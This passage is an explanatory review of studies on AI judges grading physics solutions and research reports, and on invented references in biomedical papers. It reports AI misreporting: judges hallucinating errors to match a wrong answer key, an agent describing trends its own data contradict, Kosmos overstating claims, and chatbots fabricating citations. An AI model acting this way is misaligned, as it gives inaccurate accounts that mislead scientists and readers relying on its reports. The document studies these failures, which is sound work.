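Seven errors were in side remarks. For example, a model had to find only the amplitude of a wave after it passed through a slab whose properties change over time. It wrongly described the wavelength as fixed, when the slab's boundary fixes the frequency instead. This error changes the wave's phase but not its amplitude.

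Another seven were errors in algebra or arithmetic that happened not to affect the result. In one, the model introduced the same wrong factor in two places. The factor could only be 1 or −1, so the two copies multiplied to 1.

Only two solutions had a serious fault in the argument for the answer. One was the solution to the violin mute question. The other question asked how many of a set of numbers, which come from a theory with extra dimensions of space, lie below 14. The model's solution relied on the false claim that all of these numbers except zero come in identical pairs, and it counted zero and one pair. The two nonzero numbers below 14 are actually different, about 11.79 and 11.85, but the count of three was still right.

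A physicist deciding whether to trust a result might reasonably ignore many of the 22 less serious errors, so low sensitivity to hidden errors does not mean that the judges let through 24 worthless derivations. The judges' average sensitivity to the two serious errors fell from 0.875 to 0.562 when they had the answer, but it is hard to learn much from two cases.

Some of the 130 solutions labeled "sound" could also contain errors of this kind. The people and models who labeled them had access to the reference answer, and may have read a solution less critically when its answer was right.

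### Giving the judges a wrong key

There are too few hidden errors to measure precisely how much a matching answer influences a judge. A second test used wrong-answer solutions, which are more common. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven of the judges 82 of these solutions, unchanged, and told them that each solution's wrong answer was the correct one.

With a wrong answer key, the judges flagged 65.9 percentage points fewer solutions than with the true key. They also flagged 38.9 points fewer than with no key, so a wrong key was considerably worse than none. Even judges that did well without a key were affected. Fable 5 fell from flagging 83% of these solutions without a key to 19% with the wrong one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 84% to 27%.

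The judges even passed solutions in which they had already found errors. In 177 cases, a judge without an answer key had identified the exact step that was wrong. The judges passed 98 of these solutions when given the wrong answer, compared with only two when given the true answer.

The opposite test used 50 sound solutions. The researchers presented another model's wrong answer to the same question as the correct one, and flagging rose by 0.580. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judge marked a step in the middle of the reasoning as wrong instead of reporting only that the final answer did not match. If the labels are right, those steps contained no error, and the judges hallucinated one to explain the mismatch.

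It is sensible for a judge to use a trustworthy answer key, because solutions with right answers are less likely to contain errors. Of all 237 solutions, 45% contain an error, but only 16% of those with right answers do. But the judge's verdict then partly repeats what the key already implied, so it is weaker evidence that anyone has checked the derivation. When the key is wrong, as it was for a fair number of questions in this exam, the judge can repeat the mistake and add a plausible explanation.

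### Do judges always follow the key?

An earlier Durham study, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), found the same weakness in ordinary marking. The researchers had five models mark answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions. They averaged the models' marks and measured how far these were from the human marks, as a share of the marks available. The error was 12.7% with no solution to compare against, 8.3% with the correct solution and 31.6% with a false one. The researchers made the false solutions with simple changes, such as doubling the main number or reversing a sign. On five questions worth several marks, all five models gave zero to an answer that the human markers had considered fully correct.

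The false solutions distorted absolute marks more than the ranking of the answers. The correlation between the models' average marks and the human marks fell from 0.849 with no solution to 0.772 with a false one. The faulty keys in Humanity's Last Exam also distorted absolute scores more than ranking.

When the five models marked without the correct solution, they all gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers gave zero, typically a wrong number in a plausible format. With the solution, this happened only twice. But the number of answers that all five models gave zero and the human markers gave full marks rose slightly, from 9 to 12. On a question about how much longer a 100-metre football pitch is than a 100-yard one, the models rejected an answer of 9.361 yards because the textbook has 9.4.

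Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the answer keys to simple factual questions with wrong answers, and many judges ignored the replacements. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, Llama 3.3 70B graded according to the key 96.0% of the time when the key was right, but only 36.2% of the time when the key was a random answer of the same type. It apparently relied on what it had learned in training instead.

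Llama was also one of the judges in the experiment with the 82 wrong-answer solutions, where a wrong key affected it more than any other judge. The questions probably explain the difference. A judge that can answer a school science question can recognize that a random key is absurd, but it has much less basis for rejecting a wrong key from a leading model when the problem is near the limit of what models can solve. Consistent with this, Llama followed the key on SciQ 78.8% of the time when the wrong answer was plausible.

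GPT-5 followed even the random keys 95.3% of the time. Lee and colleagues count this as a success because they were testing whether judges follow instructions, but it is a failure for a scientist who hopes the judge will catch a mistake in the key. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour outside science, in judges that check the commands AI agents send to software.

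### What a rubric needs to contain

If judges depend so heavily on reference material, it matters which part they use. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) removed parts of the rubric for 12 questions from Taiwanese national exams in subjects such as chemistry, geography and mathematics, but not physics. Six inexpensive judges (two models, each at three levels of reasoning effort) graded the same answers with each version of the rubric. Lin measured how closely the judges agreed on a scale where 1 means the choice of judge makes no difference.

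| What the judges had | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|
| Official answer and detailed marking criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well reduced agreement sharply and raised the average score by 7.4% of full marks. Lin concludes that agreement depends almost entirely on the official answer. However, the study did not test the criteria without the answer, so good criteria might have made up for some of the loss.

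The effect depended on whether the judges could work out the answer themselves. They separated good answers from bad ones just as well as before on a mathematics question, but the differences between the scores shrank to about a third of their original size on questions where they needed the answer key.

No person marked these answers, so 0.888 measures how consistent the judges were, not whether they were right. Judges that all followed the same wrong key would also agree. (The answer-only checker's balanced accuracy is also 0.888, by coincidence.) Short exam answers also differ from long derivations, and a rubric that works for one may omit what matters in the other.

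Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, compared an AI grader with human examiners on much longer work. They gave GPT-5.5 the handwritten papers of 416 candidates in a university exam and two stages of India's Physics Olympiad, along with the questions, model solutions and official rubrics. Its total marks correlated with the official ones at 0.91 to 0.97. In the final selection round, its top five students were the five the examiners had chosen for the national team.

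Agreement was weaker on individual parts of questions. In one part, students had to draw a cycle of heating and cooling on a graph of temperature against entropy. For an ideal gas heated at constant pressure, the slope of the curve is T/C, where T is the temperature and C the heat capacity, so the curve gets steeper as the gas gets hotter. The rubric gave half a mark for the correct shape but did not describe the curvature. GPT-5.5 often gave the half mark to curves that bent the wrong way, even though the model solution showed the right shape.

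The researchers then rewrote the rubric to specify which lines had to be vertical, which way the others had to bend, and which temperatures had to be highest and lowest. GPT-5.5 stopped giving the mark in the wrong-curvature cases they had identified. Its earlier errors apparently came from failing to identify which features of the drawing mattered.

A question on Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, had a similar result. One student drew a circuit instead of the required diagram of a rotation. GPT-5.5 gave the answer 2 marks out of 3, while the official mark was 0.5. After the researchers split the rubric into five specific items, GPT-5.5 also gave 0.5. Across all 40 students, the share of GPT-5.5's marks that exactly matched the official ones rose from 15% to 45%.

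These improvements may be somewhat overstated, because Pathak and colleagues wrote the new rubrics after seeing where GPT-5.5 had gone wrong on the same papers. An examiner writing a rubric for a new exam would have to anticipate the mistakes.

GPT-5.5 read the working as well as the final answer. When one student derived a formula correctly but left out a factor of two when copying it into the answer box, GPT-5.5 gave full credit, as the examiners had. But Pathak and colleagues list overvaluing the final answer among its recurring faults, since it sometimes gave too much credit for a correct-looking result despite serious errors in the reasoning. Its confidence was only a partial guide to these mistakes. In the final selection round, it marked 1,724 question parts with high confidence and no request for human review, but 87 of those marks were more than one point away from the official mark.

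## Research ideas and reports written by AI

A proposal for new research, unlike an exam question, has no correct answer to check it against. A report can also draw a conclusion that its numbers don't support, even when the numbers are accurate. Researchers therefore test a language-model judge by comparing its verdicts with those of domain experts. The experts often disagree with each other, so it isn't obvious how much agreement to expect from the judge.

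### Agreement beyond chance

Percentages of agreement can mislead because graders sometimes agree by luck. Suppose two reviewers each approve 90% of proposals at random, without reading them. They both approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the proposals and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, κ, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each gives each verdict. The two careless reviewers have a κ of (0.82 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0. Perfect agreement gives 1, and a negative value means the graders agree less often than they would by chance.

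An automated judge's agreement with experts should be compared with how often experts agree with each other. When two experts choose differently, a judge can agree with only one of them. If they agree on 60% of cases, a judge can agree with them at most 80% of the time on average, which is all of the 60% plus half of the remaining 40%. A judge that agrees with experts about as often as they agree with each other is no more of an outlier than another expert would be.

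### Which research question is less obvious?

The least favourable result for LLM judges comes from *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* by Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026). They used language models to work out the research questions behind 746 recent computer science papers. Other models then read the earlier work each paper built on and proposed five questions of their own.

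For 50 of these cases, two experts compared the published paper's question with the best of five from GPT-5.5 and decided which was less obvious, without knowing which was which. Two AI judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, applied the same rubric.

| | Chose GPT-5.5's question | Chose the published question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
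| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts agreed with each other in 60% of cases. Their agreement with the judges ranged from 22%, for Expert 1 and Gemini, to 40%, for Expert 2 and Gemini.

The table contains everything needed to calculate κ. For the two experts, the agreement expected by chance is

pₑ = 0.14 × 0.38 + 0.78 × 0.56 + 0.08 × 0.06 = 0.495

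so κ = (0.60 − 0.495)/(1 − 0.495) = 0.21. For Expert 1 and Gemini, pₑ is 0.185 and κ is only 0.04. The other three pairings of an expert with a judge give values between 0.03 and 0.06.

The experts' own κ is also low. With 50 cases, its 95% interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.48, so they may have agreed on individual cases hardly more than chance would predict. The most striking difference in the table is that the experts generally preferred the published questions, while both judges preferred GPT-5.5's. κ doesn't capture this difference because it takes each grader's overall preferences as given.

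Some of the judges' preference for GPT-5.5 may come from the study's design. The scoring compares the model's best question out of five with a single published one, which gives a judge five chances to find something it rates more highly. The published questions also came from highly cited papers, so an expert who recognised one, or knew that the idea had worked, might have judged it more favourably.

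The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and too closely tied to the papers it had read. A narrow question might be whether one paper's method still works on another paper's dataset. Sinhahajari and colleagues therefore asked the judges which question was less tied to its sources. The judges now chose the published question in 82% and 90% of cases, and their choices matched the experts' on obviousness 46% to 76% of the time.

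Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that experts' views of novelty correlate strongly with narrowness, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. A program that always chose the published question would have matched Expert 1 in 78% of cases and Expert 2 in 56%, better than either judge did. The κ values range from −0.06 to 0.19. Asking about narrowness reversed the judges' overall preference, but there is little sign that it helped them identify which questions an expert found obvious.

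For a second experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote broader questions after the researchers removed some restrictions from its instructions. The experts agreed with each other in 54% of cases and with the judges in 30% to 40%. Gemini gave its own broader questions an average of 1.46 out of 3 for non-obviousness, compared with 1.81 for its earlier, narrower ones. The higher score may reflect specific detail rather than novelty.

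### Research ideas and whole reports

A newer judge did much better in *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Three experts scored 72 ideas for AI research on six criteria: contribution, importance, novelty, novelty relative to the literature, soundness and overall quality. GPT-6 Astra wrote all the ideas, working within six idea-generation systems.

Averaged over the six criteria, the experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59. The weakest of the five judges, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 0.43. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts at least as closely as they agreed with each other on every criterion except soundness, the one the experts agreed on least.

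The comparison may slightly favour the judge. If 0.59 is its correlation with the average of the three experts' scores, averaging has removed some of their individual quirks, and the correlation with a single expert would be only about 0.50. Even that would be fairly close to the experts' 0.57.

Soundness is the criterion closest to catching errors, since it covers whether the assumptions are clear and the conclusions follow. To test what the judges' soundness scores measure, Liu and colleagues expanded short descriptions of ideas into detailed research plans without changing the central idea. For one of their systems, the average soundness score rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5, while the score for importance fell slightly. They conclude that soundness scores mainly reflect how detailed the description is.

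That may be a little harsh, because a longer plan can state assumptions that a short one leaves out, and the model could look up more literature while writing it. Still, a weak idea could probably score higher on soundness in the same way.

*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) compared complete reports. An automated system took ideas for research on language models, ran small experiments and wrote up the results. The researchers recruited 50 people online who had a graduate degree and a background in computer science or AI, and each person compared one pair of reports. Five people judged each of the ten pairs, and GPT-5.5 judged the same pairs.

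GPT-5.5 agreed with individual participants 68% of the time, while two participants who had read the same pair agreed with each other 58% of the time. The model also agreed with the majority on eight of the ten pairs.

A judge can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other by choosing what most of them prefer, without having more expertise than any of them. If four of five experts prefer report A, a judge that also chooses A agrees with 80% of them, while only six of the ten possible pairs of experts agree, or 60%. Given the 58% figure, a judge that always sided with the majority would have agreed with 72% to 78% of the votes in this study, so GPT-5.5 was not far from the maximum.

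But ten pairs is a very small sample. The 95% interval for the judge's agreement is 54% to 80%, which includes the participants' 58%. Random guessing would match the majority on at least eight of ten pairs about 5% of the time.

### Checking evidence in physics

Graders can also check a report against specific requirements. In *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure*, Mao, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 research tasks based on published physics papers. The agents chose their own calculations and wrote a report for each task. GPT-5.6-Sol graded each report against 20 criteria written for that task, worth half a point each, and separately rated how fully the report answered the research question.

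One task concerned an electron that a rotating laser field pulls out of an atom. The agent had to work out how the electron's direction changes with the laser's intensity. Gemini 3.1 Pro tested different versions of the atom's pull on the electron and reported that the angle fell steadily as the intensity rose in all of them. But in its saved data, the angle rose in some versions, and rose and then fell in others. The automated grader did not accept Gemini's interpretation, and the report scored 4.5 out of 10.

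GPT-5.6-Sol's report on the same task, which scored 9.5, had a subtler problem. One of its calculations produced a warning that the strongest laser field might be outside the range where its method was reliable, but the report described conditions there as more favourable for the method. The points total barely reflected this, although the report was marked as incomplete in the separate rating. Overall, 83 of the 229 reports (36%) that scored at least 8 did not fully answer the research question.

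Five experts with physics training then checked a selection of the grader's decisions. They agreed with 81.8% of 192 decisions overall, but with only 60 of the 79 (75.9%) about requirements essential to answering the research question.

The lower figure matters more because a complete answer has to meet every essential requirement. If a report had four such requirements and disagreements were independent, the experts would agree with all four decisions only about a third of the time. The true rate could be higher, because Mao and colleagues selected scientifically important decisions for review rather than a random sample. They also don't report how often experts agree with each other, so some of the disagreement may come from questions on which physicists would differ anyway.

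Agreement was even closer in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), where models proposed formulas to fit real scientific data. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, ran code to check whether each formula met a fixed list of scientific requirements, for example that a quantity never becomes negative.

Five experts independently checked 135 of the formulas, making 892 checks each. The judge's agreement with their majority verdict was κ = 0.82. The experts' agreement with each other averaged κ = 0.87 and ranged from 0.82 to 0.91, so the judge was at the lower end of the human range.

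In another part of the study, the judge scored, on a five-level scale, how much of a hidden formula a model had recovered. It matched the experts' score exactly in only 66.7% of cases but was within one level in 98.5%. A version of κ that penalises large disagreements more than small ones was 0.84, the same as the average between experts.

These checks found errors that a purely numerical score would miss. On one nuclear physics problem, the formula that best fitted the data included a resonance peak that does not exist. When Huang and colleagues compared pairs of formulas for the same problem, the one with the better fit also had the higher validity score in 53.6% of cases, counting ties as half, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

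### Why do the results differ?

| | What the judge decided | What it had to work with | Experts with each other | Judge with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhahajari and colleagues | Which question is less obvious | General rubric | 60% | 22% to 40% |
| Liu and colleagues | Six scores for an idea | General rubric, and related papers for some criteria | 0.57 (correlation) | 0.59 (correlation) |
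| Artiles and colleagues | Which report is better | General criteria | 58% | 68% |
| Mao and colleagues | Whether a report meets a requirement | Criteria for that task | Not reported | 81.8%; 75.9% if essential |
| Huang and colleagues | Whether a formula meets a requirement | Criteria for that task, and code | 0.87 (κ) | 0.82 (κ) |

The percentages, correlations and κ values are different measures, so the rows can't be ranked precisely. But the pattern suggests that how well a judge agrees with experts depends heavily on the type of decision. A judge can simply test whether a formula can give negative values, but to decide whether a research question is obvious, it has to estimate what other researchers would have thought of, which the experts themselves hardly agree on. The physics exam graders similarly improved when their rubrics described exactly what to look for.

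A stronger judge also helps, as the rise from 0.43 to 0.59 in the study of 72 ideas indicates. GPT-6 Astra was not among the judges of obviousness and might have done better there. But strength can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, had some of the closest agreement with experts.

Only the study of research questions compared human ideas with AI ideas. AI produced all the candidates in the studies of 72 ideas and ten pairs of reports, so a judge that systematically favoured AI ideas over human ones could still agree well with the experts in those studies. A preference for AI prose is a less likely explanation for the results on obviousness, because a language model also worded the published papers' questions.

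Automated evaluation may also match human judgements more easily when the judges are less specialised. In the study of diet and mental health answers, GPT-4's judgements matched those of lay people more often than those of dietitians and psychologists. The 50 people who compared reports had relevant degrees, but some may not have known the specific topic well.

Small samples probably explain the minor differences but not the largest one. For a single criterion, a correlation of 0.59 across 72 ideas has a 95% interval of about 0.42 to 0.72, so GPT-6 Astra's lead of 0.02 over the experts means very little. But Expert 1 chose the published question in 39 of 50 cases and Gemini chose it in 4, a gap too large to be chance.

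### Agreement is not error detection

Suppose 20 of 100 research reports contain a serious error that a reader can find only by rerunning the analysis. If the experts and the automated judge only read the text, they could agree about all 100 reports and miss all 20 errors. Close agreement would therefore show only that the judge can stand in for an expert who reads a report without rerunning the analysis.

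Artiles and colleagues asked which of two reports was better, but the better report can still contain false results. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores describe the quality of proposals and do not verify their scientific contribution, because nobody carried out the ideas. The checks of physics reports and formulas come closer to detecting errors because each decision was about a specific requirement, but they can miss mistakes that no requirement covers.

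### Kosmos, statement by statement

A more direct method is to check each statement in a report. Edison Scientific, a company that builds AI agents for research, did this for its agent Kosmos. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe the agent in *Kosmos*. A scientist gives it a dataset and a research goal, and it works for up to 12 hours, analysing the data, searching the literature and writing reports in which every statement cites a paper or the code behind it. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers.

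The researchers took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to mark each one as supported or refuted. The experts had to reproduce the result with their own analysis or look for evidence in the literature. They could not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so a persuasive but faulty analysis could not sway them. This procedure was stricter than the re-grading of physics tests, where reviewers saw the model's answer and an AI-written assessment before deciding.

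| Type of statement | Accurate | Number implied by the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Synthesis statements interpret the results, often by combining the data with the literature. There were only 19 of them, so the 95% interval for their accuracy is wide, about 36% to 77%. They still seem to be the weakest part, which is unfortunate because readers are likely to remember the interpretation and act on it.

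Mitchener and colleagues report that Kosmos tends to make overly strong claims, and they suggest that it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. In one run, Kosmos studied why cooling protects the brains of mice from injury. Its estimates of how much the main chemicals had changed matched an earlier human analysis almost exactly. Kosmos then concluded that the brain was not making more nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, from scratch. But the data recorded only the amount of each chemical at one moment, not how fast the brain was making it, so they could not support that conclusion.

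In a run on type 2 diabetes, Kosmos used several databases to test whether any of 12 proteins controlled a group of five genes. It found one statistically significant match, which involved only two of the genes and had a p-value of 0.042. Another database entry for the same protein gave a p-value of 0.31. One result just below the usual threshold of 0.05 is weak evidence when a search covers this many possibilities, but Kosmos included it in its account of how a genetic variant might protect against the disease. The researchers later found independent evidence for the role of one of the two genes, so the account may still be partly right.

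The accuracy figures come from three reports that the developers chose and describe as representative. The developers do not say how often two experts agreed about the same statement. Some "refuted" statements may reflect a reasonable difference in method. When an expert was unsure because a statement was unclear, the researchers clarified it and asked again, so the figures may overstate how accurate a reader of the original text would find Kosmos.

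A program that approved every statement would agree with these experts 79.4% of the time, close to the physics grader's 81.8%, but its κ would be 0.

For two discoveries, about Alzheimer's disease and ageing neurons, Mitchener and colleagues also tried an automated check. They gave their data-analysis agent, which Kosmos uses, the original data and Kosmos's claim, and had it test the claim in five separate runs. All five runs supported the claim in both cases. This is good evidence that the result was not a one-off mistake, but the agent could make the same error in every run, and telling it the expected conclusion may make this more likely. The physics judges accepted many wrong solutions when told that the answers were correct. The researchers' tests on data from other groups are stronger evidence, because a peculiarity of the original dataset would probably not appear there.

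Each discovery in a Kosmos report contains about 25 claims, so at the measured accuracy around five of them would be wrong. The citations let a scientist trace any claim to its source, but Mitchener and colleagues say that no automated method can reliably determine whether a claim is accurate, novel and significant. Finding the inaccurate claims still takes a specialist a lot of time.

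## Invented references and overstated summaries

Many AI tools, including Kosmos, now cite sources for the scientific statements they write so that readers can check them. But a cited source may not exist, may not support the statement, or may support only a narrower one. Readers can usually find out whether a source exists by searching a database, but they have to read it to tell whether it supports the statement. To tell whether the statement goes too far, they have to compare its wording with the limits of the study.

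### A reference that an expert missed

Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in medicine at Columbia University, once used a chatbot to polish a journal commentary. In a Chinese-language interview, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), he said he checked all the references because he knew that chatbots invent them. He still missed a nonexistent paper that the chatbot had added. The reference also got past several layers of peer review before an editor caught it, according to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*.

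Invented references are hard to spot by reading. The ones Topaz later found in published papers were correctly formatted, fitted the topic, and had plausible dates and the names of real researchers. Knowing the field may not help much, because an expert who recognises the authors has a reason to believe the paper exists. Searching for the title needs no expertise and would probably have exposed the fake at once. Still, an editor caught this one, and Topaz does not say in either interview whether the editor searched for the paper or just found it odd.

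### Screening 97 million references

Topaz and his colleagues then audited PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, and published the results as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. They covered the archive's open-access papers from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. That came to 2,471,758 papers with about 125.6 million references, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026).

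CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how the screening worked:

1. The system took references that carried a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one record in the main index of biomedical papers. There were 97.1 million of these.
2. It fetched the record for that number and scored how closely the text matched the details in the reference.
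3. A series of filters removed mismatches with an innocent explanation, such as a shortened title. A language model did part of this work.
4. The system searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If none of them had the paper, it classified the reference as fabricated. If the paper existed but the number belonged to another one, it recorded a reference error.

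Topaz told ThePrint's *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026) that the core of the method was "not AI judgment" but a check of whether a cited paper exists. This report classes the method as a computed check, with a language model helping to clear false alarms. Human reviewers validated the system and put its precision at 91%.

| Period | Papers with an invented reference | Invented references per 10,000 papers |
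|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last quarter) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

The audit found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. Most of these papers had one or two, but 246 had at least three. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were invented.

Review articles had 16.7 invented references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other types. Reviews have longer reference lists, which may explain some of the difference. The difference still matters because treatment guideline writers rely heavily on reviews.

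Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers with fake references by the time of the audit, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). That figure is a little unfair to publishers, since some of the papers were only weeks old and the publishers may not have been told about the problem. But it shows that fake references are rarely discovered unless someone looks for them.

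The audit could not determine who or what invented the references. The sharp rise began in mid-2024, which fits the spread of chatbots in 2023 and the usual publication delay. Paper mills, which sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts, may also have contributed, and they can use chatbots too.

The audit also didn't measure how much each reference mattered. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the ethicist Mohammad Hosseini calls the audit "simplistic" for treating references that a paper's conclusions depend on the same as incidental ones. Two former journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, want journals to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. Topaz would retract a paper only when the fake references are central to its conclusions, and thinks a correction may be enough for one or two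 incidental ones.

### Rare errors and false alarms

Topaz told 林 that false alarms were the hardest technical problem. Even a checker with 99.9% specificity, which wrongly flags only 0.1% of genuine references, would raise about 97,000 false alarms among 97 million references.

The audit flagged 4,046 references as fabricated. At a precision of 91%, about 3,680 of them were really invented. If the 99.9% checker found every one of these, its precision would be

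3,680 / (3,680 + 97,000) = 3.7%

so about 26 of every 27 flags would be wrong. Invented references made up only about one in 26,000 of those checked, and even a very small error rate among the genuine ones swamps them.

The actual system must have been far more specific, since a precision of 91% leaves about 360 false alarms, or one for every 270,000 genuine references. It could reach this level because it checked references in stages. If the text comparison wrongly flags one genuine reference in 1,000, and later steps clear all but one in 270 of those, about 360 remain.

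Each filter that removes false alarms can also discard fabricated references, and the validation did not measure recall. Retraction Watch reports that the validation used 500 records. If the system had flagged all 500 as fabricated, the 95% interval for precision would run from about 88% to 93%. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews, complained that the letter left out considerable detail about the methods.

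False alarms are unlikely to explain the rise over time. If the 360 were spread evenly over all the papers, they would add about 1.5 per 10,000 papers in every period. Subtracting them would lower the starting rate from about 4 to about 2.5 and the final rate from 56.9 to about 55.4, making the rise 22-fold instead of 14-fold.

False alarms are also much less of a problem for a journal that checks one manuscript at a time. With 40 references per manuscript, a checker with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag one reference in every 25 manuscripts. The author could clear that up in a minute by sending a link to the paper.

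### References outside the audit

The audit left out the 28.5 million references, 23% of the total, that had no PubMed identifier. Invented references are probably much more common among these, because an invented paper has no identifier of its own and could enter the audit only if someone, or some software, had given it another paper's identifier.

A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article makes the same point and suggests that publishers' matching software attached many of the wrong numbers. The reader had found a materials science paper with at least nine apparently invented references by searching for reference lists that credited both "J. Doe" and "J. Smith".

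In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a method that does not need identifiers. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central and three collections of preprints (papers posted before peer review). Software looked up each title in two large databases. GPT-4o-mini then removed references to non-academic sources and helped clean up badly extracted titles before a second search. The researchers searched Google Scholar for the 1.54% of references that still had no match.

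Many references that still had no match were probably real, such as papers in obscure journals. The share of unmatched references had been fairly stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues estimated the share of invented references by measuring the rise above that level. For example, if 1.0% of references had no match in 2021 and 1.3% had none in 2025, the estimate for 2025 would be 0.3%. Subtracting the earlier level removes a steady rate of false alarms, which avoids the base-rate problem, but the method gives only a total and cannot identify which references are invented.

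These are the estimates for August 2025:

| Collection | Share of references | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references in 2025 across the four collections.

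The two studies give very different figures for invented references in PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many in one month as Topaz's team found in just over three years. Topaz's rate for the last quarter of 2025 works out to about 0.013% of the references checked, roughly a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' 0.27%.

The missing identifiers and the fakes that Topaz's filters discarded probably account for much of the gap. But Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high, because anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would count as hallucination. For example, databases have had less time to list the newest papers. Zhao and colleagues report that their sensitivity tests gave highly consistent results, and that fields with more signs of AI writing had more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.441). Topaz's figure is best treated as a minimum,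 and Zhao and colleagues' as a less certain estimate of the total.

Both studies found the invented references spread thinly over many papers, which makes them harder for a reviewer to notice than a mostly invented reference list. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to publication, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. They also estimate that 78.8% of invented references got past moderators at arXiv, who screen submissions but do not systematically check references.

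Looking up references may also become less reliable, because Google Scholar may list an invented paper once a published paper cites it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries. Their own procedure accepted a reference if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited a work with the same title, so it could accept an invented paper that had been cited repeatedly.

### Do newer tools still invent references?

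How often a model invents references depends largely on whether it can search. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten models and found that accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when at least three models gave the same citation. Two models are unlikely to invent the same title independently, so agreement is good evidence that a paper exists. But this test would reject a real paper that only one model mentions, and the papers that several models mention are likely to be famous.

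The same study found no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that did not ask for any, and concludes that asking for citations leads models to invent them. Topaz's experience suggests this does not hold for every use, since he had asked for help with the writing.

Tools that search the literature invent far fewer references. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined 4,979 citations from a medical search tool and confirmed none as fabricated. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* found no invented references in cardiology when each tool returned up to ten. When the researchers asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, or 17%. All ten came after the eleventh place on a list, and nine were on a broad, emerging topic for which the researchers had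 requested 22 articles. A model may start inventing references when it cannot find enough papers to fill the requested list.

A language-model judge that only reads the text can miss invented references. Shi's *Citation Hallucination Determines Success* compared six systems that write medical research papers. One system came last, with a score of 55.5, when a single model graded the papers, but first, with 81.8, in a three-tier evaluation that included checking citations by program. The comparison does not establish which ranking experts would prefer.

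### The right paper or a different one?

A reference can lead to a real paper other than the one it names. A preprint by Shin and colleagues, which Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarised in September, tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash for this error. The models wrote 270 review articles on cardiology with web search switched on, and the researchers compared all 8,050 references with PubMed.

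GPT-5.5 had problems in 11.5% of its references, Claude in 29.2% and Gemini in 29.6%. In 77% of the problem cases, the PubMed identifier was valid but belonged to a different article. Only 0.6% of the problem cases were invented papers, or about 11 of 8,050 references if the three models wrote similar numbers of them.

The researchers then tested a language-model checker that used Chain-of-Verification, a method that breaks a check into separate questions. Experts had determined the correct verdict for 270 references, 62 of which were problematic.

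| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Problematic | 60 | 2 |
| Sound | 3 | 205 |

(The bottom row follows from the published specificity of 98.6%.)

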